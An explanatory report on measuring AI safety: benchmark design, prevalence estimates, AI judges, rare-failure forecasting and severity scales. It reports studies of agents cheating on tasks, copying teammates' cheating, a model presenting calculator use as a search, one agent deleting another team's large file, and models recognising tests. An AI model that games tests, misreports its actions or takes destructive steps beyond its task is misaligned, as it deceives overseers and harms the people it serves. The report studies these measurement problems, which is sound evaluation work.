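For a safety test, θ (theta) is how safe the system is overall, b is how difficult the prompt is, and a is how sharply the prompt separates safer systems from less safe ones. Suppose a is 1, one chatbot has a θ of 1, and a safer one has a θ of 2. They would pass a prompt with a difficulty of 0 about 73 and 88 percent of the time, and a very easy prompt, with a difficulty of −3, about 98 and 99 percent of the time. The easy prompt hardly distinguishes between them, so MLCommons would have reason to retire it.

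Exam boards can estimate a and b from thousands of candidates. There are far fewer leading AI models, and many are closely related, so an evaluator's estimates will be less certain. MLCommons has promised a paper with the technical details.

Retiring individual prompts could unbalance the whole test. If MLCommons retired all the easy prompts about one hazard at once, that category might have only a few very hard ones left. MLCommons therefore plans to recheck the balance of hazards, difficulty and language after every change, and to commission new prompts to fill the gaps. It also wants people to review prompts that its judging model flags as ambiguous. This review could matter a great deal, because research by Messing, which MLCommons cites, attributes 44 to 61 percent of the variation in safety evaluations to disagreement between judges about individual items.

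Contractors wrote the original prompts. For the new ones, MLCommons wants to add its own staff, volunteers from member organisations, vetted members of the public and hired specialists. More writers should produce more varied prompts, but more people will also have seen part of the test, and some of them might work for companies whose models MLCommons will evaluate. MLCommons plans to record who wrote each prompt, when and how they wrote it, and why the prompt was included. An evaluator could use those records to leave out prompts written by a company's own employees when testing that company's model.

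New prompts can also change a model's score even when the model itself hasn't changed. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that this model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, but 39 percent on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The newer vulnerabilities may have been harder, or the model may have seen the older ones in training, and the two scores alone don't show which.

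To keep scores comparable, an evaluator has to reuse some old prompts in each new test. Suppose chatbot A passed 90 percent of last year's prompts. Chatbot B passes 80 percent of this year's new prompts and 94 percent of a representative sample of last year's. B is therefore safer than A, and it scored lower on the new prompts because they are harder.

The same figures give an estimate of how A would have done on the new prompts. B's odds of passing were about 15.7 to 1 on the old prompts (94 passes for every 6 failures) and 4 to 1 on the new ones, so the new prompts cut its odds by a factor of about 3.9. If the old and new prompts are equally discriminating, item response theory implies that A's odds would fall by the same factor, from 9 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1, a pass rate of about 70 percent. The fair comparison on the new prompts is therefore 80 percent for B and about 70 percent for A.

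The shared prompts are the weak point because they have been in use longest and are the most likely to have leaked. A leak in a small part of the test could reverse the ranking. Suppose B had trained on some of the shared prompts and would otherwise have passed only 88 percent. The same calculation would then give A about 83 percent on the new prompts, making A the safer chatbot.

An evaluator can guard against this by checking whether the shared prompts have suddenly become easier than other old prompts kept in reserve. It can also run last year's chatbot on this year's prompts. Dyff stores each system with its settings, which would make that possible if the developer had supplied a copy the evaluator could keep.

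### Checking a test that outsiders can't see

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders can't check a private benchmark, as they could a public one, for wrong answers, ambiguous questions or a judging model that penalises a particular dialect. They may also wonder whether a company that pays membership fees has seen the questions. BetterBench, a checklist for benchmark quality, gives credit for making test data accessible, while BenchRisk rewards keeping it private.

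MLCommons replies that the methods can be public even when the prompts are not. It promises to publish its criteria for choosing and retiring prompts, and to let others audit its decisions. That would ease much of the worry about favouritism, because an auditor could check whether MLCommons had followed its own rules. It would do less to reveal bad questions, because a prompt with a complete record of its author, date and purpose could still give the wrong dose as the correct answer.

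The evaluator could let a few outside experts read the live questions under a confidentiality agreement. It could also publish questions after retiring them, so that anyone could look for mistakes in past results. To prove that it had not altered them, it could publish a digital fingerprint of the whole test before first using it, and outsiders could later check the released questions against that fingerprint. The questions that link one year's test to the next would have to stay secret for longer, and mistakes in those would do the most damage.

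## Estimating how often a hazard occurs

Suppose an evaluation authority asks a pharmacy's chatbot 1,000 secret questions and gets 41 wrong answers, a failure rate of 4.1 percent. The rate among real customers could be much lower or much higher, and to estimate it, the evaluator first has to choose its denominator.

### Attempts, people and tasks

The security start-up Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to make AI models break their rules. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a collection of safety results launched in December 2026, gives figures for 4,508 participants who made 5.7 million attempts. Only 2.8 percent of the attempts succeeded, but 1,179 of the participants, or 26 percent, succeeded at least once. Developers need the rate per attempt to check how well a filter stops a single message, and the rate per person to estimate how many determined people will eventually get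 through.

Converting a failure rate per question into the share of customers affected, or the reverse, requires knowing how the failures are distributed among customers. Suppose each customer asks a chatbot 50 questions a year, and it gets 1 question in 1,000 wrong at random. About 5 percent of customers will then get at least one wrong answer that year. If the chatbot instead fails every question from 1 customer in 1,000 and none from anyone else, the rate per question is the same, but only 0.1 percent of customers are affected.

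With AI agents, hazards are usually counted per run, meaning one attempt at a task. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises and checked every run for cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Before he told the models not to cheat, they passed 41.5 percent of runs, 26.1 percent honestly and about 15 percent with cheating. Cheating was therefore involved in 37.1 percent of their passes.

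Kouremetis contrasts his 37.1 percent with a finding of 0.3 percent by NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's figure is a share of all logs, so it is fairer to compare it with Kouremetis's share of all logs, which is 15 percent. That is still about fifty times NIST's figure, although the two audits may also have covered different models.

Some published figures don't include the number of tasks the agents attempted. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents, collected from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News, and rates 121 (3.4 percent) as severe. The percentage is a share of reports, and nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without anyone posting about them. An evaluator could use the list to decide what to test, but not to estimate how often agents misbehave.

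### From test questions to real use

The 1,000 pharmacy questions might include 250 on each of four subjects. Customers don't ask about the subjects equally often, so the evaluator multiplies each subject's failure rate by its share of real questions and adds up the results:

prevalence = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄

Here p is the failure rate on a subject and w is that subject's share of real use.

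| Subject | Wrong out of 250 | Failure rate | Share of real questions | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours and stock | 1 | 0.4% | 80% | 0.32% |
| Adult doses | 5 | 2% | 14% | 0.28% |
| Children's doses | 15 | 6% | 1% | 0.06% |
| Drug interactions | 20 | 8% | 5% | 0.40% |
| All | 41 | 4.1% | 100% | 1.06% |

The estimated prevalence is about 1.1 percent, roughly a quarter of the failure rate on the test. The estimate depends heavily on the questions about opening hours, where one more wrong answer would add 0.32 percentage points, compared with only 0.02 for one more about drug interactions. An evaluator who wants an accurate overall rate should therefore ask more questions about common subjects, even though the dangerous failures occur in other subjects.

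Weighting corrects only for the mix of subjects. If the test's questions about children's medicines are trickier than the ones parents ask, the 6 percent is too high, and changing the weights won't fix it.

OpenAI has found that hard prompts can be a poor guide to how models behave in ordinary use. It keeps a set of "Challenging Prompts" from real conversations in which its models misbehaved. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested whether these prompts could predict if a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common from one model to the next. For types whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, predictions based on the hard prompts were right 54 percent of the time, little better than chance. Predictions based on replaying a random sample of ordinary conversations with the new model were right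 92 percent of the time.

### Allowing for chance

Even a perfectly representative sample can give a misleading rate by luck. If a chatbot fails 30 of 1,000 randomly chosen questions, the usual 95 percent confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.03 and n = 1,000, the 95 percent confidence interval is 3 percent plus or minus 1.1 points, or about 1.9 to 4.1 percent. If the evaluator repeated the evaluation many times, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the width takes four times as many questions.

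The formula breaks down when there are few failures. For 1 failure in 125 questions it gives a range from −0.8 to 2.4 percent, and a negative failure rate is impossible. Statisticians often use Wilson's interval instead:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For the same 1 failure in 125, this gives about 0.1 to 4.4 percent.

If a test finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the hazard's prevalence. A hazard with prevalence p causes no failures in n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5 percent gives a p of almost exactly 3/n. A chatbot that completes 3,000 trials without a failure could still fail 1 time in 1,000. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 100,000 failures.

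Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, calculated that a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95 percent chance of including at least one failure if the true rate is about 0.003 percent. By the same arithmetic, an evaluator would need 3 million conversations without a failure to rule out a rate above one in a million.

### When the judge makes mistakes

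People can't read 3 million conversations, so evaluators usually have another AI model judge the answers. Two figures describe how good such a judge is. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that it catches, and specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. If the evaluator knows both, it can correct the rate that the judge reports:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

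Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, and flags 3 percent of answers. The corrected rate is 0.01/0.88, or about 1.1 percent. In 10,000 answers there would be about 114 real failures. The judge would catch 102 of them and also flag 198 good answers, so about two thirds of its 300 flags would be false alarms.

For a rare hazard, a small error in the specificity can badly distort the estimate. With a specificity of 0.97 the corrected prevalence would be zero, and with 0.99 it would be 2.2 percent. An evaluator might measure specificity by having people pick out 500 good answers and counting how many the judge flags. If it flags 10, the 95 percent interval for its false-alarm rate runs from about 1.1 to 3.6 percent, and the corrected prevalence could be anywhere from zero to about 2.1 percent.

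It is usually better for people to check all 300 flagged answers, which removes the false alarms directly. The 12 or so failures that the judge missed are harder to find. A random sample of 1,000 from the 9,700 unflagged answers would probably contain only about one of them.

People can also disagree about what counts as a failure. METR, which tests AI agents, describes a debatable case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). An agent wrote code to read the answers to a programming contest, mistakenly believing that the task had supplied them. METR counted this as reward hacking (satisfying a task's checks by cheating), but acknowledged that others might not, because there were no answers to steal. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found an AI judge highly effective at spotting cheating in unambiguous cases, but that finding doesn't settle ambiguous cases like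 METR's.

Published figures on AI judges often can't be used in the correction formula. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.78 to 0.82 between AI judges and people, about the same as between two people. But kappa combines missed failures and false alarms in one number, and the formula needs them separately. One of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also refused to score 12 of the sampled answers. If a judge tends to refuse the most harmful material, leaving those answers out will make a system look safer than it is.

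*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds opportunities to cheat into programming tasks, and software detects when an agent takes one, so no judge is needed. This gives a reliable count, but only of the kinds of cheating the designers planted.

### Questions that fail together

The interval formulas assume that every question is a separate piece of evidence, but many tests contain groups of similar questions. An evaluator might write ten versions of each of 300 questions about medicines, for a total of 3,000. A chatbot that doesn't know the right dose of one medicine will probably fail most of the ten versions of that question, so the other nine add little information to the first.

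Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of questions in each group, and ρ (rho) measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten versions in each group and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, and the 3,000 questions give about as much information as 545 independent ones. For a failure rate of 3 percent, the 95 percent interval widens from 2.4–3.6 percent to 1.6–4.4 percent.

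Correlation between versions affects the rule of three even more. If all ten versions of each question always gave the same result, 3,000 questions without a failure would count as only 300, and the upper limit would be 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. An evaluator can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, so the cautious choice is to count only the 300 original questions.

Rewording is still useful for finding weak spots. Emmerson and colleagues gave 18 models 1,188 items from public benchmarks, each in four rewordings and an invented work scenario. Counting only a model's worst result on each item, instead of the average, lowered safety scores by 14 to 37 points out of 100. The average is closer to what an ordinary user would encounter, if the wordings are typical, but a persistent attacker could achieve something closer to the worst-case score.

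Agents that work in teams can also fail together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, which found that agents copy one another's cheating. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. An evaluator who tests agents one at a time could therefore badly underestimate how often they cheat in a team. The cheating would also tend to come in bursts, so a long spell without it would be weak evidence that a team was safe.

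### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so a question that looks safe in one trial may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses those small chances to forecast failures that a test is too small to show.

They first estimate the chance of a harmful answer for each test question, either by asking it many times or by calculating the chance from the probabilities that the model gives to possible words. They then take the ten riskiest questions and extend the pattern to larger numbers. If Q(n) is the chance of failure for the riskiest 1 question in n, the method assumes that:

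−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

C and k are constants fitted to the ten questions. Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer (10⁻⁴), and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance (10⁻³). Making the sample ten times larger cuts the size of the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Another quarter comes off with each further tenfold increase, which gives 2.25 for 10,000 questions and about 1.69 for 100,000. The forecast for the riskiest question in 100,000 is therefore 10^(−1.69), or about 2 percent.

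A harmful answer can also be likely overall even when no single question looks dangerous. If each of 100,000 questions has a 1 in 50,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 86 percent.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on questions seeking instructions for 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. Using 100 to 1,000 questions, they forecast the highest chance of failure among as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. The method is accurate enough to justify a warning that a larger trial is needed, but not to support a published prevalence figure.

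Most of these forecasts were for the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and predicted whether the riskiest question would produce a failure more than half the time. They were right in 75 percent of cases. In all the experiments, they assumed that users would keep asking the same sorts of questions as in the test, which attackers who learn from their failures won't do.

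Researchers have since found ways to estimate small chances with fewer trials. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that alters a model's internal activity to make an unsafe copy, collects harmful answers from the copy, and corrects for how much more likely the copy was to give them than the original. If the copy gives a harmful answer 20 percent of the time, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to give it, the original's chance of giving it is 1 in 10,000. The method can estimate chances of about that size from 500 samples, while ordinary sampling would probably find no failures in that many. However, it deals with only one prompt at a time, and the evaluator needs access to the model's internals.

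*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. The software generates random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme results, makes variations on them, and repeats the process. If it keeps a tenth of the prompts in each of three rounds, and 40 percent of the last set produce results past the danger threshold, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 1 in 2,500.

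Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 trials to estimate how often models produce extremely long output. But a formula generates their prompts from word fragments, and the researchers warn against treating the results as a measure of how common such output is in real use. A pharmacy could use the results to compare two chatbots, but not to predict how many customers would run into this problem with either one.

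### Rates from real conversations

AI companies have the best data on prevalence because they hold the records of users' conversations. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Measured by message, its estimates were 0.05 percent for suicide, which also included implicit signs, and 0.01 percent for psychosis or mania. The rates per user are more alarming, and more useful for planning crisis support, because 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users was then over a million people.

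These figures measure how often people in distress talk to ChatGPT, not how often it answers them badly. To estimate how common bad answers are, an evaluator would have to multiply these figures by a failure rate. For example, if ChatGPT mishandled 5 percent of the messages with signs of suicidal thinking, those mishandled messages would make up 0.0025 percent of all messages, or 1 in 40,000.

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic counted conversations instead of users or messages in *Who's in Charge?* (2026). They had an AI model classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for ones that might distort what users believed, valued or did. They found a severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. These figures count potential rather than actual distortion, because the researchers could seldom see what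 a user did after closing the chat. An outsider can't repeat either company's count without the conversations and the instructions given to the classifier.

The replay method that Williams and colleagues tested at OpenAI is easier to check, because it produces a forecast. They took random points in recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's reply, and had the new model write its own. An AI judge then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After the new model's release, they ran the same judge on its real replies and compared the two sets of rates.

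OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be predicted as about 7 or 15. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

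Overall, the replay method predicted rates about as well as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate in 8, and those are the changes a developer most needs to know about before a release.

Replaying real conversations also reduces the risk that a model will recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort conversations, it labelled 5.4 percent of the real ones and 5.1 percent of the replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9 percent of conventional test runs.

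These rates cover only part of ChatGPT use. The roughly 1.3 million conversations in the denominator came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also left out temporary chats, business accounts, the coding tool Codex, other companies' products built on OpenAI's models, and any conversation with an attached file. Someone who uploads a medical report might get wrong answers more often than these rates suggest.

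Using the same judge before and after release can also hide the judge's errors. If it misses half of all failures in both counts, the forecast will look accurate even though the real prevalence is twice the forecast. An outside evaluator could check for this by having people label a random sample of the judged replies, if OpenAI supplied one.

An evaluator without a company's data can replay public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll did this with about 100,000 conversations that volunteers contributed to WildChat in 2023 and 2024. Their estimates for OpenAI's models were within a factor of about 3 of the real rates on average, and 95 percent were within a factor of about 11. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents. This is unsurprising because WildChat consists mostly of short chats with older models.

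An evaluation authority could use this method as a rough check on a chatbot company's own figures. If the company reported 1 failure in 100,000 replies and the estimate from public conversations was 1 in 1,000, the authority would have good reason to ask for the judge's instructions, the list of exclusions and a sample of the logs. A threefold difference in either direction would not show that the company's figure was wrong. Sheahan and Carroll could measure their errors only because they had OpenAI's private data, so other companies would have to make the same comparison before anyone could rely on the method for their models.

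### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Gray Swan's tracker includes cheating rates for 20 models working as agents. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates range from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

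Faisal describes the top rate as 62.8 percent "of scenarios", but that would be 15.7 scenarios out of 25, so the figure can't be a count of scenarios. A model that always cheats in a few situations can have the same average rate as one that sometimes cheats in every situation, but a buyer may be able to use the first safely elsewhere and would need to watch the second all the time.

Small differences between models may be due to chance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, and Faisal gives an interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent, about as wide as 140 independent runs would produce. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0 percent, just outside that interval, but its rate is uncertain too, so a buyer shouldn't rely much on their order. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between either model and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

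These rates don't measure how often agents cheat in real use. Gray Swan designed the scenarios to find out whether agents cheat, and tempting shortcuts are probably less common in ordinary work. If 1 real task in 50 offered a shortcut like those in the test, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat in about 0.016 percent of tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash in about 1.3 percent. A company running a million tasks a day would have about 160 cheated tasks with GPT-6.2 Astra and 12,600 with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

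A company's instructions to its agents could change those numbers, and possibly the ranking. In Kouremetis's hacking exercises, the strictest warning against cheating cut the overall rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more when warned. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes its results for each environment, so a buyer who knows which environments resemble its work can replace the equal weights with its own.

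## Rating severity and publishing the result

A cheating rate counts a deleted file and a skipped check as one cheat each. To compare hazards, an evaluator also has to judge how bad each one would be.

If a pharmacy chatbot gives the adult dose for a small child, the severity of the error depends heavily on the medicine, because an overdose might cause a stomach ache or destroy the child's liver. Severity also depends on how many children are affected, since a chatbot can repeat the same mistake to thousands of families before anyone notices.

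*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) assesses irreversibility separately from severity. It considers whether people can contain the harm, regain control of the system, restore its technical state and restore society to how it was. The pharmacy could do the first three within an hour by switching the chatbot off and reinstalling yesterday's version. None of that would help a child with permanent liver damage, so an evaluator of medical chatbots should also ask whether the patient would recover.

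Finally, the evaluator considers whether anything would stop the mistake before it hurt someone. CERT/CC's *Safety Impact*, a guide for people who handle software flaws, gives a lower rating to a failure that a system's operator could easily correct. Suppose the chatbot gets 1 in 2,000 questions about children's medicines wrong, half the parents notice the right dose on the label, and 1 in 10 of the remaining children becomes seriously ill. The chance of serious illness is then 1 in 40,000 per question, or 25 cases per million questions. An evaluator can count the label as lowering either the likelihood or the severity of harm, but counting it as both would make the chatbot look safer than it is.

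### One wrong dose on three scales

The US Department of Defense rates hazards in its equipment using MIL-STD-882E (2012), a standard with four levels of severity. Catastrophic covers death, permanent total disability and losses of at least $10 million. Critical covers permanent partial disability and injuries that put at least three people in hospital. Marginal covers injuries that make someone miss a day of work, and Negligible covers anything less.

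Software companies mostly rate the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), or CVSS, sets out the current version of the scale. An analyst records how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how the attack would affect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system and of others connected to it.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates every entry in the AI Incident Database from Negligible to Catastrophic in 13 categories of harm. MIT FutureTech published cut-offs for ten categories in a version of the scale it used to survey experts. In that version, injuries without a death are at most Minor, 1 to 99 deaths are Substantial, and more than a million deaths are Catastrophic.

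Here is how the wrong dose comes out on each scale, depending on what happens to the child:

| Scale | Child spends a night in hospital and recovers | Child dies |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Marginal (second lowest of 4) | Catastrophic (highest of 4) |
| CVSS 4.0 base score | 0 | 0 |
| MIT survey scale | Minor (second lowest of 5) | Substantial (middle of 5) |

The CVSS score is zero because nobody has broken into anything. If an outsider could remotely overwrite the chatbot's table of doses without a password, the same wrong answer would be scored High (7.0 to 8.9 in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws). FIRST excludes the number of customers affected and any threat to life from CVSS's scope. Users can add a safety rating for their own circumstances, but only for injuries that result from someone exploiting a flaw. CVSS is therefore the wrong tool for rating a chatbot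 that gives bad advice when no attacker is involved.

The military and MIT scales differ because their users have different jobs. An engineer responsible for one aircraft needs to treat any death as the worst outcome, whereas MIT needs higher levels for disasters that could kill millions. Even scales with identical labels can define them differently. The safety rating in CVSS takes its four levels from an industrial standard, IEC 61508. They have the same names as the military levels, but a single death is rated Critical, which is below the top level. Readers therefore learn little from a "critical" rating unless the evaluator names the scale.

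Psychological harm is hard to place on any of these scales. In CERT/CC's guide, distress that would send several people to therapy still counts as Negligible. Gomez and colleagues tested ten incidents against criteria for deciding which ones need an international response. Two of these were the chatbot Grok's generation of non-consensual deepfakes, which reached about 6,700 images an hour, and psychological harm to chatbot users. Both scored 3 out of 5 in several categories, but neither reached 4 in any category, and the scale had no way to add scores across categories.

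Gomez and colleagues escalated both cases under their criteria, after grouping many small harms into one. But that step required a severity of at least 4, which neither case had reached by the scale's definitions. The escalation therefore seems to have rested more on the researchers' judgment than on the scale. MIT has since added a separate category for psychological harm to its tracker, but the tracker still rates incidents one at a time and so misses harm that builds up across many.

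The tracker's ratings come from a language model. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, estimated from spot checks of an earlier version that about 20 percent of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a person's. These differences were more common in categories without numerical cut-offs. MIT now reports that the model agrees with the experts' consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. Mylius also warns that a 3 for privacy isn't meant to be as bad as a 3 for physical harm, so scores shouldn't be averaged across categories.

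### Multiplying likelihood by severity

Risk assessors often combine the two judgments in one formula:

risk = likelihood × severity

If severity is a real quantity, such as money lost or days in hospital, the product of probability and severity is the average loss to expect. Many assessors instead score severity between 0 and 1, as BenchRisk does for the ways a benchmark can mislead people. A score works well enough for hazards of roughly similar size, but it can give badly wrong results when one of them is a disaster.

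Suppose a minor hazard has a likelihood of 0.001 a year and a severity of 0.2, and a catastrophic one has a likelihood of 0.000001 and the maximum severity of 1:

- minor hazard: 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002
- catastrophic hazard: 0.000001 × 1.0 = 0.000001

The minor hazard scores 200 times higher. If the minor hazard would put one child in hospital for a night and the catastrophic one would kill a million people, the expected loss is a thousandth of a night in hospital from the first and one death from the second. The formula ranks them the wrong way round because the cap makes a million deaths only five times as bad as a night in hospital. The catastrophe would need a severity of 200 for the two to rank equally.

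Raising the cap would remove this error, but someone would then have to decide how many nights in hospital are as bad as a death. Many organisations avoid the question by using a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity in which each cell has a rating such as Low or High. On the military standard's matrix, the catastrophic hazard above would be Serious, and the night in hospital, which counts as Marginal harm, would be only Medium. This ranking is the reverse of the formula's, and clearly better.

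Risk matrices can give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks, as Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). One of his examples uses a two-by-two grid that divides both scales at 0.5. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 is rated medium, and one with 0.375 for both is rated low. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives 0.065 for the first and about 0.14 for the second, so the "low" risk is more than twice the "medium" one. Cox also found that a matrix can do worse than choosing at random when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a pattern that AI hazards may well follow.

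Defenders of matrices reply that people use them to start a discussion rather than to do arithmetic. Julian Talbot, a risk consultant, argues in *What's Right with Risk Matrices?* that discussing where to place a hazard is often more useful than the rating. Cox himself did not call for a ban, but advised caution and a careful explanation of the judgments behind each cell.

Talbot's defence works for a team that talks in person, but readers of a published assessment didn't hear the discussion. An evaluation authority should therefore publish its estimates of prevalence and severity separately, with the reasons for each. A hospital and a bookshop could then weigh the same two figures differently.

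### AILuminate's five grades

By contrast, MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark grades chatbots as Poor, Fair, Good, Very Good or Excellent, based on the percentage of answers that break its rules. For the top grade, the limit is a fixed 0.1 percent. No system had met it when Ghosh, Luger and colleagues described the method in *AILUMINATE* (2025). They chose such a strict limit to encourage progress. For the other four grades, MLCommons divides the chatbot's percentage by a reference system's percentage.

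MLCommons sets the reference figure at the second-best score among models that have fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open licences. At least two freely available models will therefore always earn a Good or better, so no company can claim that a Good is technically impossible.

The table shows what each grade would require with a reference system that breaks the rules in 2 percent of its answers, and with a better one that breaks them in 1 percent.

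| Grade | Rule | Reference at 2% | Reference at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of answers | 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference | Up to 1% | Up to 0.5% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference | 1% to 3% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference | 3% to 6% | 1.5% to 3% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference | 6% or more | 3% or more |

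Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve, which would raise the standard for everyone. A chatbot that broke the rules in 2 percent of its answers would be Good by the old reference and only Fair by the new one. If MLCommons kept the old grade, a Good from one year would mean something different from a Good two years later. If it recalculated the grade, the grade would fall even though the chatbot hadn't changed. Readers can interpret the grade under either policy as long as the report gives the date and the percentages for both the chatbot and the reference.

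Relative grades do have a practical advantage when the test changes. If a new set of prompts makes every system fail twice as often, the ratios stay the same and so do those four grades.

Comparing a chatbot with a reference also reduces the effect of mistakes by the AI models that judge the answers. MLCommons designed its judge to let few bad answers through, so it often flags good ones. Ghosh and colleagues say much of this error cancels out because the judge is equally strict with the reference. Some error remains, however. Suppose the judge catches every bad answer and also flags 1 percent of good ones. If 1 percent of a chatbot's answers are bad and 2 percent of the reference's are, the judge will flag about 2 and 3 percent. The ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and the chatbot gets a Good when it should have gotten a Very Good.

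The Excellent grade doesn't use a reference, so the judge's errors don't cancel out. The official test has about 12,000 private prompts, which sets the limit at 12 flagged answers. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 good answer in 500 would flag about 24 answers from a perfect chatbot and deny it the grade. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a system's margin of error can span more than one grade.

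The overall grade also does not account for severity. An answer that helps someone build a weapon counts the same as one that defames a politician. Suppose the test had 1,000 prompts in each of its 12 categories, and a chatbot failed 12 percent of those on suicide and self-harm but only 1 percent of the rest. Its overall rate would be 1.9 percent, which is a Good by the 2 percent reference. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each category, and a school choosing a chatbot should look at those first.

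### Pass marks, rankings and descriptions

Ghosh and colleagues wanted a single grade because people without technical training have to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a system. A pass mark serves those people best. It also gives regulators and insurers a definite standard to refer to, and lets developers know in advance what they have to achieve.

Severity thresholds are hard to set. Under California's SB 53, some incidents count as critical only if they kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Gomez and colleagues point out that a breach causing documented psychological harm among 10,000 users would fall below both limits. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25 percent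 for defining how much risk it would accept, and many of their thresholds depended on words such as "severe" without defining them in measurable terms.

Ranking companies avoids the need to set a pass/fail threshold. It can also embarrass them into improving, and it can show that a precaution is practical by identifying a competitor that already takes it. Stelling and colleagues make this case for their own scores, which ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

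A ranking alone would show that Anthropic came first, but not that it earned about a third of the available marks. Stelling and colleagues also warn that when companies judge their own risk against their competitors', standards can slip across the whole industry without any company appearing to fall behind. MLCommons partly protects AILuminate's relative grades against this by picking the safest small models as its reference, but the grades still wouldn't show a general decline.

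A plain description gives the failure rates, the circumstances and the likely harm, and leaves the decision to the reader. Chadda and colleagues chose this format for their prototype. It is the most honest of the three formats, but busy people are the least likely to read it. Experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) said that policymakers tend to read evaluation reports only at a high level, and that other evaluators make more use of them.

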